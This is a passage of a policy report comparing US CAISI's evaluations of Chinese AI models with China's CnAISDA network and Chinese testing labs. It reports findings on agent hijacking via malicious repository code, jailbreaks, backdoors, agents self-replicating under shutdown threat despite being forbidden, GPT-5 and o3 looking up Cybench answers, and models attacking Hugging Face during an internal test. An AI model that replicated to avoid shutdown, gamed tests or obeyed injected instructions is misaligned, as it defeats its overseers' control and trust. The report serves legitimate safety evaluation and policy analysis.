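The most obvious complaint is that CAISI's assessments can be political. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Asia Society thinks CAISI's connection to "sometimes politicized" assessments of Chinese companies makes it an awkward diplomatic counterpart.

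The announcement also said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. That claim came from a comparison with one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. The American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Seven months later, CAISI reported roughly the opposite about DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would probably have left that result out if it were only producing propaganda.

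Another complaint is about the choice of tests. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes an online thread that called the DeepSeek evaluation "a hit piece" because CAISI used benchmarks that outsiders cannot see. CAISI's report says that CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It also makes sense to keep some tests private, because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training, which would inflate its score.

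The gap also appears outside the private tests. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, GLM-5.2 got barely a third of Mythos Preview's score. But nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, so the critics are right that readers have to take part of the evidence on trust.

The comparison of safeguards is more open to question. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any filters the developer had added, but tested the Chinese models without extra filters. It explains that a company running a downloaded model would get it without them. The comparison is useful for someone deciding what to install, but it does not show whose training makes a model safer. CAISI was more generous to Z.ai when testing abilities. It used the company's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

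Some members of Congress want more criticism of Chinese models. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in these models. The reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give no results on either. Whatever the reason, dropping the subject might make CAISI a little easier for a Chinese body to work with.

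### Which risks do the tests cover?

Cyber is CAISI's strongest area. It can give a model individual puzzles, ask it to build a working attack from a known flaw, or have it try to break into a whole simulated network. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the results are specific enough to act on. The testers concluded from Kimi K3's one success that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, "when directed to do so and given initial network access".

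CAISI also has a good record on agent security. NIST calls agent hijacking a key area of focus for the office. According to NIST, CAISI's early experiments tested attacks on agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces and accounts from researchers at ETH Zurich. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own private benchmark.

The published evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI asks models sensitive questions and records how often they answer and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models it was compared with, but the test does not measure accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts as much as a correct one. To find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, testers need to measure uplift, the subject of CAISI's draft guidance from November. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological and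 nuclear weapons with expert agencies such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The 2026 reports on Chinese models contain no score for chemical weapons.

Backdoors are in CAISI's mandate but are even harder to test for, and IFP describes building such tests as an open research problem. A backdoored model might behave normally until it receives a particular trigger, so ordinary tests could easily miss the backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned more broadly in a joint November report that Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

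CAISI has published very little on loss of control. None of its reports on Chinese models gives a score for how often a model deceives its operator, copies itself or resists shutdown, the kinds of behaviour that the British institute set out to study in 2023. The cyber tests are relevant to escape, but the testers told Kimi K3 to attack, so the results don't show whether a model would do so without instructions.

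The closest CAISI has come is its research on cheating. According to NIST, staff read records of what agents did during tests and looked for solutions the designers had not intended. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, they found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer or a walkthrough on the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. They found none for the other models, including DeepSeek's R1. In one case, GPT-5 found a published solution and submitted the secret code it contained.

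The same method would also work for testing loss of control, although looking up an answer is very different from escaping human control. A test of whether a model resists being stopped also needs an agent with tools, a task it can pursue in more than one way, and people who read what it did, not just its score. CAISI has all of these, so the lack of published work on loss of control seems due more to priorities and money than to a lack of skill. Its recent guidance on handling incidents during training and testing may be a sign that its priorities are changing.

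### The Energy Department's secret tests

The most sensitive publicly known testing of a private company's models happens outside CAISI. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, has worked with the national laboratories in a Top Secret environment to assess whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society, which describes the programme, says the Energy Department and the NNSA are the only parts of the US government that have run classified evaluations of frontier models as an ongoing practice. Trump did not order classified cyber testing until June 2026.

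Testing for nuclear risk needs this arrangement more than testing for most other risks. Judging whether a model's answer about a weapon design is dangerous requires knowing whether it is correct. The people who know are not allowed to tell an AI company, so Anthropic can supply the model but cannot grade its answers.

The NNSA and Anthropic nevertheless used this work to develop classifiers, programs that sort ordinary conversations about nuclear science from dangerous ones so that developers can block the dangerous ones. They are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A government can therefore share a safeguard while keeping the questions and answers secret, which would be relevant to any talks with China about weapons.

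### What could CAISI offer a Chinese partner?

CAISI's methods would be the easiest thing to share. It runs its tests in Inspect, software that the British institute makes available, and some of its most informative benchmarks are public. A laboratory in Shanghai could download GLM-5.2, run ExploitBench and check the American result without asking anyone, though it shouldn't expect an identical score. CAISI's assessment gives GLM-5.2 21% on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment with Britain, published six days later, gives 24% on what appears to be the same test. The American and Chinese sides would want to understand small differences like this before debating larger ones.

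CAISI also has access to unreleased American models, but it cannot share that access. The models belong to the companies, and the government may object even when a company does not. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, for fear that foreign adversaries could jailbreak it. For a closed American model, CAISI could realistically offer only to run agreed tasks itself and send back the scores, which the Chinese side would have to trust without being able to verify them.

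The private benchmarks are a smaller problem. If the tasks in PortBench reached a developer in either country, the developer could train a model on them, and the scores would lose most of their meaning. The partners could write new tasks together, but CAISI has little staff time to spare. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing data without handing it over. Such tools might one day let each side test a model without seeing the other's questions.

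CAISI would have to bring in the Energy Department to test for nuclear risks, and it would need other agencies for much of the testing in biology and chemistry. It also has no access to Chinese models before their release, or to versions of closed Chinese models with the safeguards removed. A Chinese partner with that access could offer CAISI something it cannot get from models it can download.

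## What is CnAISDA, and does it speak for the Chinese government?

CnAISDA has no testers, so it could not give CAISI that kind of access by itself. It might help CAISI reach the Chinese laboratories that do test models, and possibly the Chinese government. How much it could help with the government depends on its official standing, and the evidence on that is mixed. Senior figures say the government supports the network, but no founding order is publicly known and no ministry has said it is in charge of the network.

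### From rival bids to a network

After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, some Chinese AI experts began to want one. The idea came up in June 2024 at the conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where several Chinese speakers warmed to it after comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute. In July, the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" at its Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for five years. Singer and colleagues point out that the decision grouped this goal with pandemics and cybersecurity and didn't state which AI risks the system should address. According to AI Frontiers, many observers nevertheless expected a national institute that would test frontier models in China.

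Several groups seem to have wanted to become China's AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. He later led a new institute in Beijing, known as Beijing-AISI, which works like a safety institute for the city. Shanghai got a similarly named body in July. In a September speech at the United Nations, Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. A website with the same Chinese name existed by that month, but DigiChina found no people or organisations named on it. No official announcement came for months afterward.

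The network that appeared in February 2025 includes neither of the new city institutes. But Zeng's research institute is a member, he appears on the network's website, and the network's Chinese name is the one from his slide.

Singer and colleagues think a coalition suited the government because it did not have to choose between rival organisations. A coalition also had precedents in Canada, France and India, which had all divided the work among existing organisations. The observer writing in Geopolitechs called CnAISDA a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, and suspected that the government had not yet decided what it wanted. Both explanations could be right, since officials who had not defined the job would have had little reason to choose who should do it.

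CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. More than 150 people registered on site and more than 140,000 watched online, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue Lan, the institute's dean, chaired the meeting and introduced the network as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute.

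### The eight members

| Member institution | Kind of body |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University in Beijing; the network's address and telephone number are here |
| Peking University | University in Beijing |
| Institute of Automation | Research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory |
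| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute; co-organiser of the Paris launch |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; works on standards and model testing |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and industry-support body under the same ministry |

CCID differs from the other members. It had played little part in international discussions of AI, and much of its work is for industry associations, including the one for semiconductors. It also offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent the "development" side among so many people who work on safety.

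BAAI presents a practical problem for CAISI because the US government put BAAI on the Entity List in March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch. The listing bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. Talking is still legal, but according to AI Frontiers, the exact limits are unclear on a technical subject like AI, and the listing is likely to discourage contact. An American official could probably attend a seminar with BAAI, but would want a lawyer's advice before sending it test software.

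No ministry and no AI company is a member.

### The people behind it

CnAISDA owes much of its weight to four people who were already well known.

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He heads Tsinghua's College of AI and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, and President Xi has praised his work in a public letter. Yao is also one of the bluntest people in China about AI risk. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

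Xue Lan has closer ties to policy. He is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. He and Yao both co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems.

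Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the network's main public spokesperson, although its website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues examined it. She leads a Tsinghua centre that has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. In 2019 she led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. In an article for the *South China Morning Post* the day after the launch, she admitted that few people were hopeful about scientific collaboration because of geopolitical tension, but urged the major AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks.

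Zeng Yi sits on a national committee on AI governance and served on the UN's advisory body on AI. He has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025, China Daily (2025) still described him as dean of Beijing-AISI, his earlier institute, so CnAISDA did not absorb its rival.

The four seem genuine in their concern. Yao had been organising the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, since before the network existed, and he has warned audiences in China as well as abroad. Beijing may well have chosen the four partly because foreigners like to hear them. Singer and colleagues think the government's support comes mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions.

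Their influence at home is harder to measure. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues take the session as a sign that the network's views were gaining influence. But the expert who briefed it was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. He too has since warned that AI could escape human control, so the concern extends beyond CnAISDA's network.

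### Two names

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety. The English name reverses the order, leaves out "research" and uses "association" instead of "network". Singer and colleagues suggest the order may be deliberate, to emphasize safety to foreigners and development at home. "Association" may also help avoid confusion with the International Network.

The organisers do not seem to have settled on an English name for CnAISDA before they launched it, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the wording. The Institute for AI International Governance puts "development" first in the headline of its launch report and "safety" first in the last paragraph, and Fu called the body a network in her article.

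The Chinese word for safety, 安全 (*anquan*), also means security, and in Chinese policy it covers much that Western safety researchers do not have in mind. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, require companies to carry out 安全 assessments that are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree to test a model's 安全 while having quite different tests in mind.

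### The six proposals from Paris

At the launch the network presented a short document, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. It makes six proposals:

1. Build a global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations as the main forum and the national safety institutes holding discussions on common risks. Countries should know about the most advanced systems and be able to curb dangerous models.
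2. Cooperate against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. Seek scientific agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross, set early-warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, and spend more on safety research.
4. Share information among governments, companies and researchers about standards, regulation and technology.
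5. Work together on technical safeguards through research networks, expert panels and the exchange of tools.
6. Help developing countries with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety testing.

The third proposal is the most striking, because French and Indian officials had announced their institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. But the Chinese and English versions of the document differ slightly. The Chinese text of the third proposal calls for early warning about dangerous systems and has no word for "thresholds". The Chinese text of the fifth calls for an international expert group on risk identification and on "testing and evaluation" (测试评估), which the English shortens to "assessment". These differences may just be loose translation, but a reader at CAISI who saw only the English would miss the clearest reference to CAISI's work.

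None of the six proposes that two countries test the same model. The wish to curb dangerous models is also in tension with Fu's article, which defended open-source AI against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness also makes problems easier to find. That may be true, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

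### The 2025 plenary and the company commitments

CnAISDA's first big event after Paris was a three-hour session on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, none of the conference's main sessions had focused on safety before. The speakers included the Turing Award winners Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. His warning was notable because CAICT advises the government and helps write standards.

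The session also produced the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, a voluntary code for companies. "Security and safety" in the title translates one Chinese word, 安全. The code updates the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which 17 companies had signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. CAICT, which runs the alliance's secretariat, led the work on both versions, while CnAISDA seems to have contributed only its name and a platform for presenting the code.

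*《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025) sets out the framework's seven commitments in full. Companies promise to have a team responsible for safety, to test models before releasing or updating them, to protect data and infrastructure, and to be open about what their models can and cannot do. The sixth commitment, on research into frontier risks, now includes a promise to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. The seventh is new and covers international cooperation.

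The text is weaker on testing than it first looks. Its testing provisions focus on a large model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on its performance in fields such as education, health care, finance and law. A company could follow them without finding out whether its model can hack a power station or resist being shut down. The text doesn't mention loss of control or include a promise to give outside testers access to a model before its release. Such access is the central point of CAISI's agreements with American developers.

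It is also unclear who has signed. Concordia AI reports that five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joined the original 17, which would bring the total to 22, including DeepSeek. AI Frontiers says DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The accounts may differ because a company could remain on the 2024 list without having endorsed the new text. DeepSeek's status matters to CAISI, which has tested more models from DeepSeek than from any other Chinese company.

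CAICT plans to encourage compliance through disclosure, testing and verification, but so far there is little evidence of compliance. By July 2025 CAICT had published 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic and of little use for judging any one company. AI Frontiers says that none of the Chinese companies that signed a similar international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, had fulfilled it.

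### The 2026 workshop

The network's next known event, and apparently its latest, was the closed-door workshop in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. It was smaller than the 2025 session and much more technical. Yao presented Tsinghua's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei, also from Tsinghua, spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a "maturity model" for AI safety, a scale for grading how well developed an organisation's or system's safety capabilities are.

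The discussion of mutual recognition is probably the part most relevant to the United States. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's test results if the tests meet an agreed standard. A global AI governance plan from the 2025 conference had already included a call for shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The idea has therefore lasted at least a year, although no country is known to have taken it up with CnAISDA. Mutual recognition would require more trust than joint testing, because each side would have to rely on tests it had not run.

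American delegates attended the conference, but that does not mean CAISI was there. Asia Society wrote that same month that US officials, including CAISI's, had not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

### Staff and money

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research team or budget. By contrast, they estimated that the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff. In AI Frontiers that October, they reported that CnAISDA still had no staff or money of its own, and no website in Chinese.

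Nothing public since then points to a change. Three of the four co-hosts of the 2026 workshop were units of Tsinghua University, whose Institute for AI International Governance published the account of it. The speakers presented research from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. CnAISDA could have a small, unpublicised budget, but a few university staff could organise its visible work alongside their other duties.

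This arrangement makes CnAISDA dependent on its members. If Tsinghua lost interest, it is hard to see who would answer the telephone.

### Does it speak for the government?

The evidence for government support has grown stronger. In February 2025 it came from insiders. Fu wrote that the network was "established with government support", and the Tsinghua institute said the same in its report on the launch. Huo Fupeng also confirmed the support at the July 2025 session. He directs a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's powerful economic planning agency. Concordia AI calls his statement the first public confirmation by an official.

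Huo's appearance also fits Singer and colleagues' guess, made a month earlier, that the NDRC was the department behind the network. But he runs only a centre at the commission, and "support" could mean anything from regular funding to permission to hold a meeting in Paris.

CnAISDA's links to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are weaker evidence that it speaks for the government. Two of its eight members, CAICT and CCID, answer to the ministry, and the director of one of the ministry's laboratories spoke at the launch. These links do not make the ministry the supervisor of the other six members or of the network as a whole.

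CnAISDA claims to represent China in dealings with safety institutes abroad. It made this claim before the Paris launch and repeated it in July 2026. The state supervises all eight members, and a vice mayor of Shanghai opened the 2025 session, so the government must know about the claim and has evidently let it stand. This is good evidence that CnAISDA has official approval to speak to foreigners about AI safety, but not that it can promise them anything. According to Asia Society, none of the network's leading figures has formal authority to negotiate. They have less direct influence because the Foreign Ministry, which does negotiate, lacks technical staff and relies heavily on outside experts, including Xue's institute.

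Recent policy announcements do not suggest that the government has given the network a larger role. On 3 November 2026 an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said that China would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Wang also called on countries to coordinate how they disclose vulnerabilities and to build trust in one another's systems, much like what CnAISDA proposed in Paris. But 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, does not mention CnAISDA.

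Some people in CnAISDA have official roles in setting standards, but they hold them through other bodies. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* lists Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair of a working group on AI safety under TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and Wei Kai of CAICT as a vice-chair. CnAISDA's website features both men. The other three vice-chairs come from organisations that don't belong to CnAISDA: the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology.

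At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for work on mutual recognition of test results between countries. CAISI would probably need this group's agreement to get a test method into Chinese standards, and CnAISDA could introduce CAISI to the chair.

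## Who can test frontier models in China?

Zhou Bowen, who chairs that standards group, also runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has the fullest public record of any Chinese laboratory of testing for dangerous capabilities. It has tested Chinese and American models for risks including hacking, deception and self-replication. CAICT also tests models, and teams at Tsinghua University and elsewhere in Beijing build benchmarks and tools. China therefore has people who could do the technical work of a joint assessment.

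They seem to have little early access, though. Their best-documented tests were of models that the public could already download or use. The government requires checks before a chatbot's public launch, but these mostly concern politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful answers.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied it to 18 models.

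The framework sets a red line and a yellow line for each risk. The red line is an outcome that nobody should tolerate. The yellow line is an early warning, a concrete way in which a model could help cause that outcome. Testers draw the lines by considering where people would use the model, who might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is lower.

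None of the 18 models, all available by 10 July 2025, crossed a red line. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 | New tests in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models possibly yellow | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Yes |
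| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given | No |

(Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer.)

The green results are a little less reassuring than they look. The laboratory tested Claude Sonnet 4 but not Claude Opus 4, the more capable model that CAISI used in its DeepSeek comparison that September. It also found that newer models' safety scores were gradually falling in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. In biology and chemistry, it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models and wanted more detailed work before claiming anything further.

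The laboratory used OpenCompass, an open-source Chinese testing platform, for coding, reasoning and mathematics. It also used the British institute's Inspect software, which suits tests where a model uses tools and files over many steps. CAISI runs its own tests in Inspect, so it could probably run a task written in Shanghai without much rewriting. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the 2025 results as a sign that Chinese testers were converging with American and British ones in the risks they studied and their methods.

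The latest known version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is 1.5, dated 15 February 2026. It covers tests of 13 models available by the end of January, eight of them Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The self-replication test is the most relevant to loss of control. The testers put an agent in charge of an AI service on a cluster of computers and asked it to keep the service going as demand changed, without telling it to copy itself. In the earlier version, larger models within a family were more prone to replicate, and models with explicit reasoning tended to be more restrained. A threat of shutdown could make some agents try to replicate even when the testers had forbidden it. The new version adds an automated process that keeps shrinking the service to reclaim resources. The agent can respond by starting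 an independent copy in a part of the cluster that the process will not reach.

CAISI has published nothing this close to a test of whether a model resists being stopped. A weakness of the design is that an agent that copies itself to keep a service running may be overzealous in doing its job rather than trying to avoid shutdown. To tell the two apart, testers would want to see what the agent does when it has no service to protect, or when a person with clear authority tells it to stop.

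Another of the laboratory's experiments measured how often malicious code in an outside repository tricked AI agents. At first, all ten models failed between 82% and 95% of the time. When the testers added an explicit safety reminder to the instructions, the failure rate fell to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and to 21% for GPT-5.2, but it was still 70% for xAI's Grok 4 and between 60% and 89% for the six Chinese models. A state-backed Chinese laboratory published these figures even though they make three American models look much better than any of the Chinese ones. That should reassure officials in Washington who expect Chinese test results to favor Chinese companies.

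The laboratory's cyber tests could also complement CAISI's. With two Chinese partners, it built PACEbench, which includes networks of several machines, attacks that depend on one another, and real defences such as web firewalls. CAISI's simulated network, by contrast, had no active defenders. In the first round of PACEbench, none of the seven frontier models tested got past the firewalls, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. Liu and colleagues expanded the benchmark to 32 environments. On a separate set of hacking puzzles, they found that models could solve easy and medium tasks but failed at tasks that needed long planning, and rarely recovered from their mistakes.

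That finding quickly became dated, since Kimi K3 completed one full attack on a simulated network in July 2026. Version 1.5 predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, the strongest Chinese models of the summer, so it cannot show whether they had crossed any of the laboratory's own lines.

The laboratory appears to have respectable but limited resources. The update has 21 authors, though the number of full-time staff could be quite different. In an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, the team left out the best closed models because of "practical constraints". It let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and then tried 30 hijacking attacks on four open models. The attacks succeeded less often when the models used instructions that one agent had rewritten during its stay. But with only 30 attacks, a single one changes the success rate by more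 than three percentage points, and one model's entire improvement came from one attack.

The laboratory chose its models from those already available. It presumably used GPT-5.2 and the other closed models much as a paying customer would, without access to the versions with reduced safeguards that CAISI often gets, so it may underestimate what those models can do. It has the same access to open-weight Chinese models as CAISI, unless the developer cooperates and gives it more.

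### CAICT, the government's think tank

As a ministry's think tank, CAICT is closer to the state than the Shanghai laboratory is, but its published tests are narrower.

In November 2025 it released full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced techniques to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. These tests cover misuse, and the results are specific enough for another laboratory to compare with its own.

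CAICT has since broadened its plans. In February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds tests for deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. But *AI Safety in China #26* points out that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the benchmark. The first results were for agents that run on phones and other personal devices. These agents produced little harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. It was unclear when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks.

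It has also usually published its benchmark results without naming the models. That spares companies embarrassment, which may be why they cooperate, but CAISI could do little with scores it couldn't match to specific models.

Loss of control has not been a priority for CAICT. Its November 2025 report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control of very advanced AI "medium-low" because it considered the risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, though it called for long-term monitoring and preparation. The ranking predates the OpenAI incident of July 2026, and CAICT would probably estimate the likelihood differently now.

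### Tsinghua and the Beijing institutes

Tsinghua has many of the people needed for testing but works more like a group of research teams than a testing service. Days after the OpenAI incident became public, Sina's *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026) reported that a Tsinghua team had proposed a framework for predicting loss-of-control behaviour. Other Tsinghua researchers worked with Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, on a security framework for OpenClaw. These frameworks and the benchmarks Andrew Yao presented at the network's workshop are good material for a discussion of methods, but they do not yet provide the record of regular testing under fixed conditions that CAISI would need to compare results over time.

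Tsinghua may have an advantage in access to Z.ai's models. The company grew out of technology that the university transferred to it, and personal ties from that kind of history can get a researcher an early look at a model. But governments cannot base an agreement on informal favours.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the city institute that Zeng Yi leads, has its own benchmark for frontier risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a framework for both evaluation and governance. The institute has also released a tool for checking OpenClaw's security. The institute is outside CnAISDA, but 18 of the benchmark's 21 authors also list a laboratory at the Institute of Automation, which is a CnAISDA member. CAISI could probably reach much the same team through the institute or through CnAISDA, and should count it only once among China's testers.

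BAAI, the Beijing academy, is the weakest of the five candidates for testing frontier models. Its FlagEval platform mainly compares models' general abilities. AI Frontiers credits the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT with evaluating AI systems for risk, but describes BAAI as a convener and a hub for technical development in Beijing. American trade restrictions would also complicate work with it.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

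Some of the most regular testing in China comes from outside the state. Concordia AI, which describes itself as an independent social enterprise, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Concordia repeats its tests as new models come out, because one-off evaluations do not show how risks change.

The first version, from late 2025, covered models from 15 developers and gave each model a risk index in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Over the previous year, the highest index for any model rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. These record highs cannot fall, and they reflect only the riskiest model, so they are little guide to a typical one. Results differed widely between companies. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models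 stayed at low risk throughout, while the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families spiked early and then improved in some areas.

In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July. The first update, in August, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The archive of AI Safety in China includes both findings. Some of the rise might come from changes in the tests between versions, so the old and new figures can't safely be treated as one trend. But the direction matches what CAISI found that summer about Chinese models' cyber abilities.

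Concordia's independence has limits too. It wrote the 2025 framework with the Shanghai laboratory. In November 2026 it and Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai. An evaluator that writes safety rules with a developer has a reason to judge that developer's models leniently. It also has a better chance than most evaluators of seeing those models early, if the developer is willing.

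Concordia's platform is probably the easiest Chinese source for outsiders to use, because it tracks named model families and treats loss of control as a separate category. But Concordia cannot commit the government to anything, and companies don't have to answer its questions.

### What must a company do before launch?

Unlike American law, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, discusses the requirement for testing before deployment in *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about where the Chinese and American approaches overlap. The Chinese regulator can keep a service off the market, whereas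 CAISI can only ask a company for a model before its release.

The required tests, however, mainly cover risks other than those CAISI focuses on. In 2024 the standards committee TC260 set out what an assessment should contain. It listed 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and human reviewers had to find at least 90% of a sample of answers acceptable.

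Such a content check is almost the reverse of a test for dangerous capabilities. The checker asks a forbidden question and passes the model if it refuses, whereas a refusal only hinders someone testing for cyber risk. A chatbot could pass a test of thousands of political questions and still be able to break into a company's network.

The two kinds of test overlap a little. Jailbreaks can defeat both political filters and weapons filters, so a laboratory that is good at probing one has some of the skills to probe the other. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT wrote in its 2025 report that Chinese and foreign tests often use similar methods, but that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

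Another gap in the filing system is that it applies only when a company offers a service to the public. The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any launch, and a Chinese company could have the same kind of accident with a model that no regulator had yet seen.

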